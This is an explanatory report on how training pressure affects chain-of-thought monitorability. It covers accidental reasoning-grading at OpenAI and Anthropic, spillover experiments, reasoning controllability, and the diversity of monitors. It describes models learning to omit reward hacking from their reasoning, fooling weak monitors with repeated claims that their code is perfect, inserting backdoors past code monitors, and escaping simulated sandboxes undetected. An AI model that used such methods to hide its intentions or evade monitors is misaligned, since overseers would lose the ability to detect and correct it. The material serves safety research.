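Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning uses graders, language models that read a record of each attempt and score it. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders could also read the chain of thought in parts of the training of recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the problem after building a system that automatically detects such grading and running it on past training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw a draft of the paper and published a review.

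OpenAI then looked for damage in four ways. It first compared the scores that graders gave with and without access to the reasoning. The two sets of scores agreed about as often as those from two graders that could not see the reasoning and had slightly different instructions. This rules out a large effect but not a small one. As Redwood points out, if a change of instructions alters 3% of scores, the ordinary variation would hide a 1% change caused by the reasoning.

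Second, OpenAI tracked an overall monitorability score, which it had introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability* and which combines results from a suite of tests. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training, and Redwood had no major objection to the measure. OpenAI's tests can also detect a decline, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*. But the score could have stayed steady during training because the grading lowered monitorability while something else in the same training raised it.

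The third check avoids that problem. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 Instant again and found that the accidental grading had not affected its monitorability score. It did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, so the evidence for that model is weaker.

OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately applied known amounts of pressure to the reasoning, for example by rewarding it for sounding more confident. The amounts it tried were not enough to change the properties it targeted, even though in all but one experiment the pressure affected more samples than in any released model. Redwood found this compelling for the properties OpenAI had tested, but other properties may change faster.

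### Anthropic's repeated leaks

Anthropic's first known case arose partly from unclear priorities. In 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. In a passage quoted in *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the models from revealing harmful information in their reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another about this, which came to light only when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked about it. Anthropic said the exercise had led it to change training in ways meant to make reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

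Two technical errors followed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes the first, which exposed the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes, mostly near the end. Anthropic noticed this error but missed a larger one, which affected Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later Claude Mythos Preview.

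In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* disclosed the larger error. Anthropic had given the code that calculates rewards access to the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. Redwood's review of the OpenAI case gives 8% for all three models, but the update gives that figure only for Mythos Preview.

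Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the estimates and added newer models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the new figures and notes that they are lower bounds.

| Model | Episodes used in training that exposed the reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
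| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

Anthropic admitted that it had previously believed almost all the leaks were fixed, only to find more.

The revised figures also change the estimate of how easy the error was to catch. Redwood had suggested that someone could have found it by reading 100 random examples of what the reward code received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance of seeing at least one bad example is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. At 0.2%, the August estimate for Opus 4.6, the chance is only about 18%. A manual check of that size would probably have caught the leak in Mythos Preview but missed it in Opus 4.6, when there was still time to fix it before training Mythos Preview.

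Redwood also proposed an automated test, in which a developer changes the reasoning in a stored attempt, leaves everything else alone, and checks whether the reward changes. The test could cover far more attempts than a person could read.

### Exposure and pressure

Showing a grader the model's reasoning affects training only if it changes the reward. A commenter on Redwood's post *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* argued that it would not have done so here, because the three kinds of task have results that can be checked and the grader has no reason to consider the reasoning. Another commenter replied that graders often judge attempts partly against the developer's general rules for the model, and those would count against a stated intention to misbehave. Even a grader asked only whether the task was complete might mark down an attempt if the reasoning stated a plan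 to cheat.

Both could be right about different episodes. A program that compares a final number with the correct answer will ignore the reasoning. But Anthropic said the exposure extended in some cases to preference models, which are trained to predict which response people would prefer, and an admission of cheating could easily change their scores. The 8% and 5.1% figures therefore measure how often pressure was possible, but not its strength.

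Anthropic's evidence is less reassuring than OpenAI's. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time when its reasoning was long, while earlier models almost never succeeded. In April, Anthropic called this a modest but notable change in the model's ability to control what its reasoning reveals, and said the leak might have contributed. By August, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believed the leak had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, although it saw no evidence that the reasoning had become less faithful.

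The link to the leak is still uncertain. Mythos Preview was far more capable than its predecessor, and greater skill could also help a model keep a secret. On a second test of secret side tasks, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the earlier Opus model, depending on the setting. Anthropic found that replacing Mythos Preview's reasoning with a paraphrase did not hurt its performance on mathematics problems, which suggests it had not developed a private code for them.

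A reader of Redwood's post suggested comparing how well Mythos Preview controls its reasoning on office, science and computer-use tasks, where the leak occurred, with how well it does so on software engineering, where the leak did not occur. If grading caused the change, the model might have more control on the first group of tasks. Such a difference would suggest that grading played a role, especially if earlier models showed no difference. But finding no difference would not rule out the leak as the cause, because a habit learned on one kind of task can spread to others.

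### A rare admission

News of the grading had raised concern about deploying the affected models. Redwood's reviewer concluded that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of that added concern. Much of the remaining concern was about statements too rare to affect an average. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had taught these models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things in their reasoning.

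Redwood gives a hypothetical example. Suppose a model reveals a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected grader scores, and the grader lowers the score for those attempts and no others. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the penalty would fall on

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all attempts, or 1.5 in every 100,000. (Redwood's review prints 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.) Over the course of training, the model might learn to leave out the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same.

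None of OpenAI's published measurements would clearly show this. In a comparison of graders, the scores would match 99.9% of the time. The monitorability score might not change either, because it measures whether a monitor can predict particular kinds of behaviour in the test suite, and the model might reason about those as openly as before.

Its developer could probably still monitor such a model in use. If the model tried to do something damaging that required planning, the plan would probably appear in its reasoning. The developer would mainly lose evidence about the model's aims, which could otherwise help it decide whether to deploy the model or how to change its training. Redwood adds that the model might misbehave in subtle ways without writing about them, and pass its problems on to later models trained on its outputs.

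There are reasons to think this did not happen. OpenAI's staff, or models they use to look for anomalies, may have read enough attempts to notice a power-seeking goal that appeared in one of every thousand. Staff told Redwood that they considered the example unlikely but could not share the reason. They might still have missed something less alarming but still informative.

How convincing the evidence looks therefore depends partly on trust in OpenAI. Redwood found the analysis very reasonable if the undisclosed details support OpenAI's conclusion, but not at all convincing if OpenAI had chosen what to report to reassure readers. OpenAI shared the draft early and added answers to the reviewer's most important questions. Outsiders who examined the models' behaviour had not found the problem, and Redwood's earlier post about Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning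 free from such pressure.

### Why a small share can matter

The effect of a penalty on just 1.5 attempts in 100,000 depends on how many attempts there are. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the run, which is commercially sensitive. Redwood guesses that it might have involved ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If an average attempt used 10,000 tokens, an assumption made here for illustration, there would have been a billion attempts. The affected grader would have scored 15 million of them, and up to 15,000 of those would have contained the admission.

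A simple calculation shows what that could do. Let *q* be the probability that the model makes the admission, δ the penalty for it, and η the strength with which one attempt changes the model. Assume that training can adjust the log-odds of the admission, log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), independently of everything else. With a policy-gradient method, each graded attempt lowers the log-odds by ηδ*q*(1 − *q*) on average. When *q* is small, the effect after *N* graded attempts is approximately

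1/*q*<sub>N</sub> = 1/*q*<sub>0</sub> + ηδ*N*

Here *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.001 and *N* is 15 million. If ηδ is 0.001, then 1/*q* rises from 1,000 to 16,000, so an admission that used to appear once in 1,000 attempts now appears once in 16,000. If ηδ is 0.00001, then 1/*q* rises only to 1,150, and the admission becomes about 13% rarer. The share of attempts affected is the same in both cases.

Neither value of ηδ is an estimate for a real model. Developers usually average each update over many attempts, which reduces the influence of each attempt. But a real network uses the same weights for many kinds of text, so penalties for other admissions could also make this one rarer.

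Redwood also argues that even after multiplying the amount of reinforcement learning by 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, the result could plausibly exceed the amount in almost all research on how quickly training damages monitorability, and that the training involved a more capable model. Correcting the slip makes this less certain, because 15,000 attempts is fewer than the roughly 51,000 responses in each run of the *Steering RL Training* benchmark. The larger multiplier would be right if the reasoning changed 1% of the grader's scores. Redwood considers that possibility elsewhere, and OpenAI's comparison of graders could not rule it out.

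### What a dose-response experiment would measure

Redwood mainly asks how much training it takes for weak pressure to damage monitorability. OpenAI's pressure experiments partly answer this, since most of them affected more samples than the accidental grading did, but they don't show whether the same amount of pressure could suppress a rare admission. Comparing the models in Anthropic's series can't show this either, because they differ in much more than the share of episodes that exposed their reasoning.

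An experiment would first have to measure both the strength of the pressure on the reasoning and the number of attempts. Redwood suggests taking the average difference between a grader's scores with and without the reasoning, and dividing it by the standard deviation of the reward during training. A result of 0.01 would mean that seeing the reasoning changes the score by an average of 1% of the reward's standard deviation.

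Researchers would then need to know how strength and quantity trade off. Redwood assumes a linear relationship, so that a million attempts at 1% strength would change the reasoning about as much as 10,000 at full strength. The simplest policy-gradient methods should behave this way when the learning rate is small. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against the assumption, but says that teams training frontier models probably know much more. Researchers could test the assumption by training one copy of a model each way and comparing the damage.

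The damage must also be something that an average cannot hide. Researchers could give a model a hidden aim, train it to mention the aim in 0.1% of its reasoning, and then apply different amounts of grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 47,000 samples from each model. With 1,000 samples, they would expect one admission before the grading and either none or one afterwards.

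If the model admitted its aim less often after training, it might be concealing the aim or might no longer have it. To tell which, the researchers would also need a held-out check of whether the model still acted on the aim. If it did so just as often but mentioned the aim less, the grading would have caused obfuscation.

Each dose of grading would need several runs, along with ungraded runs for comparison, since chance can change how often a model says something rare. Researchers should also vary when the grading happens. Redwood suspects that the first error in Opus 4.6 could have affected the model's behaviour despite its tiny share of training, because it occurred near the end. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on models of different sizes before applying the results to a frontier model.

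Even a reliable estimate of how much direct grading is safe would not guarantee readable reasoning. Redwood thinks spillover into the reasoning from grading outputs and training on the outputs of earlier models could plausibly matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI.

### Current policies

Both companies now say they avoid training against the reasoning, though their rules differ in scope. OpenAI warned against strong pressure on the reasoning in March 2025, after its experiment with a monitor in the reward. In a May 2026 post that its president, Greg Brockman (2026), shared, it said it avoids "penalizing misaligned reasoning during RL". Taken literally, this covers penalties for bad intentions but not every reward that depends on the reasoning, such as one for brevity. OpenAI calls chain-of-thought monitors a key layer of defence, so it has a lot to lose from mistakes.

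On 5 December, Anthropic (2025) updated its published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had "continued" its practice of not training on the model's chain of thought. In April 2026, it said that it does not train against any monitoring of reasoning or activations, with two exceptions. One was the technical error. The other was training on some transcripts from earlier models, which Anthropic had selected with the help of filters that had access to the reasoning. Selecting transcripts this way still puts some pressure on the reasoning.

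Anthropic relies less on reasoning monitors than OpenAI does. It has little confidence that any frontier model will fully describe how it reasons, and says that reading a model's reasoning is not generally a reliable way to detect harmful intentions. Redwood notes that preserving monitorability was therefore not one of Anthropic's top priorities, and does not treat the leaks as typical of Anthropic's safety work.

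The August risk report set a more measurable goal for Anthropic's new controls, which is to keep leakage below 0.1% of episodes, according to a summary on the brokerage site Webull. Nobody has yet shown that 0.1% is safe. It is far below the 2.7% for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but still more than ten times the share affected by the first error in Opus 4.6.

Comparable measurements would show more about the effects of these policies than the share of exposed episodes does. In April 2026, OpenAI released data and code from its monitorability tests so that other developers could report results on the same measure, although some tests depend on private or restricted data. It also updated the published evaluations of older models, back to o3, with their results. If Anthropic ran the same tests on models with different amounts of leakage, outsiders could at least look for large differences, though finding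 a suppressed admission would still require a test designed for it.

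## Does an explanation stay faithful if it is never graded?

Not training against a model's reasoning protects monitoring only if ungraded reasoning stays informative. Baker and colleagues expected that it would, at least if developers avoided putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. But training that grades only the final answers can also alter the reasoning, and so can changes to the model's design or to the text it learns from.

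In 2025, Korbak and colleagues warned that training a model's answers to score well with a preference model could also put some pressure on its reasoning. Experiments have since confirmed that it does, at least in small models.

### How a penalty on answers reaches the reasoning

*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, identifies two mechanisms. In one, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to make everything it writes look safe, including its reasoning. The researchers call this *parametric* spillover because it passes through the model's parameters, or weights.

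The other mechanism, *conditional* spillover, arises because a model reads its own reasoning before it answers. Suppose an agent passes its tests by cheating on every attempt. It gets a reward of 1 for passing and loses 1 if its answer admits the cheat. The answer admits the cheat 80% of the time when the reasoning mentions it and 20% of the time when the reasoning leaves it out. The average reward is then 0.2 when the reasoning mentions the cheat and 0.8 when it doesn't. Training therefore makes reasoning that omits the cheat more common, even though the penalty depends only on the answer.

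Both mechanisms appear in the policy gradient. Let *x* be the prompt, *z* the reasoning, *y* the answer and *P*(*y*) the penalty on the answer. The penalty changes the weights θ in the direction given by the average of

−λ*P*(*y*) · [∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*z* | *x*) + ∇<sub>θ</sub> log π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*, *z*)]

The first gradient makes reasoning less likely if it led to a penalised answer, which is conditional spillover. The second adjusts how the model answers for a given piece of reasoning. It causes parametric spillover because it changes the parameters θ, which the model also uses to produce the reasoning.

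The researchers propose a remedy for each mechanism. *Reward targeting* removes the first gradient, so the reasoning is trained on the task reward but not on the penalty. In the example, both kinds of reasoning would then receive a reward of 1, and training would not favor the silent one. *Mind and face* uses one model to write the reasoning and another to write the answer, so the second gradient changes only the model that answers. Each remedy leaves the other mechanism in place, so there is reason to combine them.

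### Three tests of spillover

The researchers trained Qwen models on three tasks, each with a penalty for something in the output. They then checked how often the same thing appeared in the reasoning, which they never graded, and averaged the results over ten runs.

In the first task, a model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a Python script. The script stored a random correct answer, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading it there. One version of the penalty applied whenever the output contained the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. Another applied whenever a language model judged that the output discussed reading the script's code.

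In the second task, a model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and the penalty applied if the output contained the derivative written out in full. In the third, the correct answers were again random, but each question came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. The penalty applied if the output mentioned the hint.

| Task | Reasoning after training with the penalty | Result with both remedies |
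|---|---|---|
| Answer stored in a script | Mentions reading the script less often | No spillover, and reward stays high |
| Factoring a derivative | No longer contains the full derivative | Full derivative mostly returns, at the same reward |
| Question with a hint | Mentions the hint much less often | Mentions the hint about as often as without a penalty, but reward falls close to zero |

The remedies therefore worked in two of the three tasks. On the hint task, each remedy on its own also kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the reward.

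The derivative task is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader pointed out that a model whose reasoning no longer contains the full derivative may have stopped computing it, since the prompt demonstrated a method that avoids that step. The researchers agreed that the model had greatly changed how it reasoned, not obfuscated its reasoning. That leaves two tasks in which the model kept doing something it no longer mentioned, and the remedies fixed this without a serious drawback in only one of them.

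Penalizing a single word also gives weaker evidence than using a judge, because a model that stops writing "verifier" might still describe the script in other words that a careful monitor would understand. The judge looked for any discussion of reading the code, so a drop in its detections is better evidence that the information was gone.

The models in these tasks were penalised for mentioning certain behaviour, but they could carry it out without writing about it. The researchers say their results are therefore consistent with earlier evidence that models seldom hide behaviour that requires them to write out the steps. Spillover mainly threatens reasoning that models write down from habit, which Korbak and colleagues called propensity.

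### Omissions that carry over to new tasks

A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B suggests that spillover can spread beyond the tasks used in training, so a developer who checks only those tasks could miss it. The models answered four kinds of multiple-choice question, each with extra information they had been told to ignore. Training rewarded them for using the information anyway.

In one kind of question, the extra information was a set of leaked grader scores that favoured a wrong answer. In another, it was the user's mistaken belief. In the third, the model had to choose between pieces of code, and the extra information was a leaked, narrow set of tests that a faulty piece would pass. In the fourth, the morally corrupt option benefited the user.

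The researchers trained each model on three of the four kinds and 800 ordinary questions, then tested it on the fourth kind. They also tested it on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief. No model's training included these medical questions. A language model penalised any sign of the cheating, either in the trained model's reasoning or only in a short summary written afterwards by the trained model.

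When the penalty applied to the reasoning, the models cheated on the trained tasks at close to the maximum rate, but a monitor reading the reasoning flagged almost nothing. The same happened on the fourth task and the medical questions. When the penalty applied only to the summary, the models again cheated on the new tasks, including the medical ones, and did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, which nobody had graded.

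The published graphs show the clearest of four runs, so they establish that this can happen but not how often. Part of the effect may also have depended on the special tags that marked the extra information during training. When the researchers removed the tags and wrote the information into the question as ordinary prose, the effect was weaker but still present. Among Qwen3-8B models trained with the penalty on the reasoning, it appeared clearly for two of the four tasks.

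The experiment can't show whether grading summaries does more or less harm than grading reasoning, because the penalty on summaries was stricter. The researchers made it stricter to imitate commercial training, where developers generally hold answers to a high standard. But commercial training seldom rewards cheating while punishing its disclosure, as both sets of experiments did. Nobody has measured how much spillover normal training causes.

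Commercial models have all been trained to give answers that look acceptable, and their reasoning has generally remained useful for monitoring them. *Monitoring Monitorability* found frontier models "generally—but not perfectly" monitorable, and reading their reasoning caught more than reading their actions alone. Either training the answers changed the reasoning only mildly in those models, or enough useful reasoning survived the change.

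### Doing more without writing

Reasoning can also become less informative because a model no longer needs to write it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined several stages of development using two proxies for monitorability. The first is *no-CoT capability*, which is how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning. A model that does this well has less need to write its plans down. The second is *CoT controllability*, which is how well a model can control what its reasoning shows. High controllability lets a model write at length and still leave its plans out. The two proxies roughly match the two reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for trusting written reasoning.

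The study found that no-CoT capability rises as *perplexity* falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and for a text of *N* tokens it is

exp( −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*t*<sub>i</sub> | *t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>i−1</sub>) )

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token *t*<sub>i</sub> after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

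One plausible reason for the link is that human writing leaves out many steps. To predict what follows "37 times 43 is", a model has to give 1,591 a high probability without seeing any working. A model that predicts such passages better has probably learned to do more of the working internally.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, also reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models, which have finished only the first stage of training, and the no-CoT capability of the finished products. A correlation across models could partly reflect other improvements made at the same time. But it is bad news for a policy of leaving the reasoning alone, because lowering perplexity is the whole purpose of that first stage. A developer cannot abstain from it and still build a better model in the usual way.

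The design of the network matters too. In an ordinary transformer, information passes through a fixed number of layers before the model must write a token. A *looped* model sends it through the same layers several times. A network with 50 layers that loops four times can perform up to 200 layers' worth of consecutive steps between one token and the next. The argument from necessity still applies, but only to much longer calculations.

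Reports that GPT-6 Astra uses this design, also called recurrent depth, alarmed some safety researchers. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, Kahn (2026) quotes their worry that it is a step towards opaque reasoning, and OpenAI's chief scientist's reply that the company is committed to keeping chains of thought interpretable. OpenAI's November study also found that some architecture changes increase what models can do without a chain of thought.

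Developers may not be able to tell how loops affect monitorability from how much a model writes. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tested two Ouro models at different numbers of loops on eight tasks, and the reasoning stayed about the same length on most of them. Between four and eight loops, changes in length correlated only weakly with changes in monitorability (0.25 across 32 comparisons, not statistically significant). Changes in performance did not explain the changes in monitorability either.

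The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, has measured models' no-CoT capability, which is their ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor an estimated 40 minutes. The best previously tested model had managed problems of about six minutes. Many harmful actions need less planning than a 40-minute competition problem, so a model with this ability might carry some of them out without any written plan for a monitor to find.

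### Control over what the reasoning shows

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their reasoning was encouraging. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction for the reasoning, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of attempts in which the model's reasoning follows the instruction.

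Across 13 models, scores ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. The models usually understood the instruction, and many noted in their reasoning that they were breaking it but continued. Telling a model that someone was monitoring its reasoning raised the score only slightly. An automated search for better prompts raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly disappeared on new kinds of instruction.

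Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. Length might matter so much because it gives a model more chances to slip. Suppose a model trying to leave something out slips at random, once every 10,000 words on average. It has about a 90% chance of getting through 1,000 words without a slip, but only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000. If it becomes ten times more careful, its chance of getting through 30,000 words rises to 74%. Long reasoning can therefore keep a monitor effective for several generations of models and then stop doing so quite suddenly.

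AISI's December results are consistent with part of this account. According to 凤凰网, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, but still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested only explicit instructions and did not report how often models omit things in ordinary use.

Low scores in March may also have reflected a lack of practice. In a fine-tuning experiment reported in April, researchers trained models to follow one set of instructions about their reasoning, then tested them on CoT-Control. The average score rose by 5.9 percentage points, or 5.0 excluding the one type of instruction that closely resembled the training. The gain is modest, but the models were trained on a different test, and a developer could accidentally produce a similar gain while teaching a model to follow instructions in general.

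Low scores were not universal either. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong CoT control, which as of October was still higher than any current model's. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because CoT-Control did not exist yet. Cheng adds that Gemini models in general, even weaker ones, have more control than OpenAI's.

A low CoT-Control score is only partly reassuring. CoT-Control measures whether a model can omit something on request, whereas the small Qwen models in the spillover experiments learned to omit things because training rewarded it. A model that can't follow an instruction to leave something out of its reasoning may still have learned to do so in training. OpenAI similarly notes that monitorability could decline through other mechanisms even if control stays low.

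### Reinforcement learning and data from other models

OpenAI's two studies appear to disagree about how reinforcement learning affects controllability. The March study found that the controllability score of one open model, OLMo-3-7B, fell by more than a factor of ten as it trained on mathematics, but the November study reported that reinforcement learning can increase controllability.

Both can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics rewards correct answers, so a model could lose the habit of paying attention to style instructions while it works. Training that also rewards following instructions carefully could strengthen that habit in the answer, and the habit could spread to the reasoning because the same weights produce both. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by training copies of one model on each kind of task.

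Evidence on other qualities of the reasoning is just as mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) takes its title from the possibility that reinforcement learning with checkable answers makes reasoning easier to monitor without anyone aiming for it. In Anthropic's earlier experiment, training that graded only results raised faithfulness at first, but the gains soon levelled off.

A model's reasoning can become hard to read even if it is never graded. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* examined 14 models and found that three trained on outcomes, DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Claude models' reasoning was more legible. A lack of grading doesn't fully explain the problem, because DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping its reasoning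 in one language.

OpenAI's November study found that training on text written by other models can also increase controllability. A developer may keep graders away from a new model's reasoning but train it on text from an older model whose reasoning was graded. The new model could then learn to leave out whatever the older one did. To know whether a model's reasoning is unaffected by grading, a developer would need to know the history of its training data as well as its own rewards.

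### A wider decline in monitorability

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might erode. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) followed up with results from the institute's own tests. They report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected.

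One of their experiments shows why losing informative reasoning would matter. Models tried to escape from simulated *sandboxes*, environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. A newer model, identified only by the code name Derwent, escaped undetected in 32% of its attempts.

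AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual practice as reading both a model's reasoning and its actions. The institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The result still suggests that developers cannot count on monitoring actions to make up for reasoning that has become less informative.

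Like other comparisons between generations of models, these tests can't show whether grading caused the decline. OpenAI's study is more useful for identifying causes because it looks separately at pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and data. But its two proxies measure what a model can do, so a model could score high on both and still write its intentions down.

### How much of the prohibition survives

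The spillover experiments show that training a model to leave information out of its outputs can also suppress that information in its reasoning, so Mowshowitz's distinction between training on outputs and training on reasoning does not fully hold. Banning training on outputs as well would rule out most of the training that makes a model useful. Supporters of the ban therefore need to do more than leave the reasoning ungraded, such as using separate models for reasoning and answers, and even that failed on one task in three.

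The results offer less support for grading reasoning directly. The most relevant comparison comes from Google, in a passage of the Gemini 4 Argon safety card that Cheng quotes. In a small training run that was not part of any product, graders could see the reasoning. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% while hacking-related terms in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from graders, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

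Leaving the reasoning ungraded helped in one small training run. But perplexity, architecture and inherited data have effects from one generation of models to the next, so a developer who never grades the reasoning in any run can still end up with a model that is harder to monitor than the last.

Defenders of training on internal signals can argue that developers lose less by training on reasoning if it will fade as a safeguard anyway. This argument would be stronger if reasoning had already stopped being useful. AISI sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself, but it still considers monitoring worthwhile. If developers grade reasoning while it is still informative, a single training run could destroy a safeguard that might otherwise have lasted for several generations of models.

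This evidence gives more support to Anwar and colleagues' proposal to train reasoning to be informative. If reasoning loses information even when nobody grades it, developers have a reason to do more than protect it. They would still have to show that such training keeps working as models need to write less each year.

It would also help to know how fast the decline is happening. OpenAI has promised to report controllability in the system cards of its frontier models, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It has also published how the perplexity of its base models relates to the length of task they can do without written reasoning, and draganover wants every leading developer to do the same. Developers know a base model's perplexity before they train it further, so they could use that relationship to estimate early on how much a reasoning monitor will miss.

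## Can a check be kept that training has not touched?

If developers learn less from written reasoning with each generation of models, they have to choose carefully which checks to use up in training. Many people on both sides of the dispute agree that developers may train on some measures of good behaviour if they need to, but should keep different kinds of measures for validation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a strict version of the rule in a short comment. He sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, because good behaviour in training is only a stand-in for good behaviour when the stakes are high. But he wants developers to have at least one test that shows what the model is really thinking, and never to train on it or on anything remotely similar. He considers written reasoning the best candidate for such a test and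 would like to have several.

One of Goodfire's critics wanted to reserve interpretability tools for testing models, and so objected to selling them to frontier companies for use in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Nanda's reply to similar worries, which was that interpretability includes many techniques, and they need not all fail together. If linear probes fail, nonlinear ones may still work, and losing the probe for one concept may leave the probes for others intact.

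The choice of which test to keep out of training depends partly on which tests will keep working. OpenAI describes monitorability as central to its safety cases, which are its arguments that a system is safe enough, but it expects reasoning to become harder to monitor as models scale. Activations will still be there even if a model writes very little, but the tools for reading them are less mature. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are "poorly understood".

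### Why the checks must fail differently

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases. If their errors are independent, both miss the same case only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss 10%, and the second monitor adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

0.01 + 0.09ρ

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of only 0.2 raises the share to 2.8%, almost three times the independent figure.

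Now suppose that training against one monitor makes it useless. Only the other monitor then catches bad cases, so at least 10% get through instead of 1%. If that monitor has also degraded and now misses 40%, then 40% get through. Both monitors raise fewer alarms than before, which the developer would also see if the model had improved.

Testing two monitors before training can't rule out that they will fail together once training begins, even if they miss quite different cases at first.

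A 2026 experiment with Qwen3-8B looked for such joint failures. The model wrote short programs and could cheat by hard-coding the answer to the one test that determined its score. The researchers penalized it according to one detector's suspicion and tracked five others. Four of the six detectors were language-model monitors, based on a weak model and a strong one, and two were probes. To measure how well each detector separated cheating from honest work, they used

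*d*′ = (average suspicion of cheats − average suspicion of honest work) / standard deviation

Training against a weak monitor tended to make the probes worse at detection, and training against a probe tended to make the monitors worse, though the estimates were imprecise. The model rarely learned to evade the strong monitor, and training against it seemed to improve most of the other detectors.

In one run against a weak monitor, the model learned to state hundreds of times that its code was perfect. This completely fooled the weak monitors. The strong monitor still treated the cheats as suspicious, but it began to treat honest programs as suspicious too, since they came with the same claims. Its *d*′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25, although the model had not been trained against it.

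The experiment covered one model in one environment, so the exact pattern may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that a detector can become less accurate even when it is kept out of the reward. Sometimes this happens without any penalty. In a similar coding environment, ordinary reinforcement learning with no probe in the reward reduced the AUC of general deception probes from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found the equivalent problem in ungraded reasoning.

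Combining different monitors may make training against them safer. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert hidden flaws, or backdoors, into code. When trained against a monitor that saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used it to argue that the backdoor was harmless. When the reward included both monitors, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without alerting the monitor that read it. But a developer who trains against both kinds of monitor must find a third kind to leave out of training.

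### How a reserved check leaks

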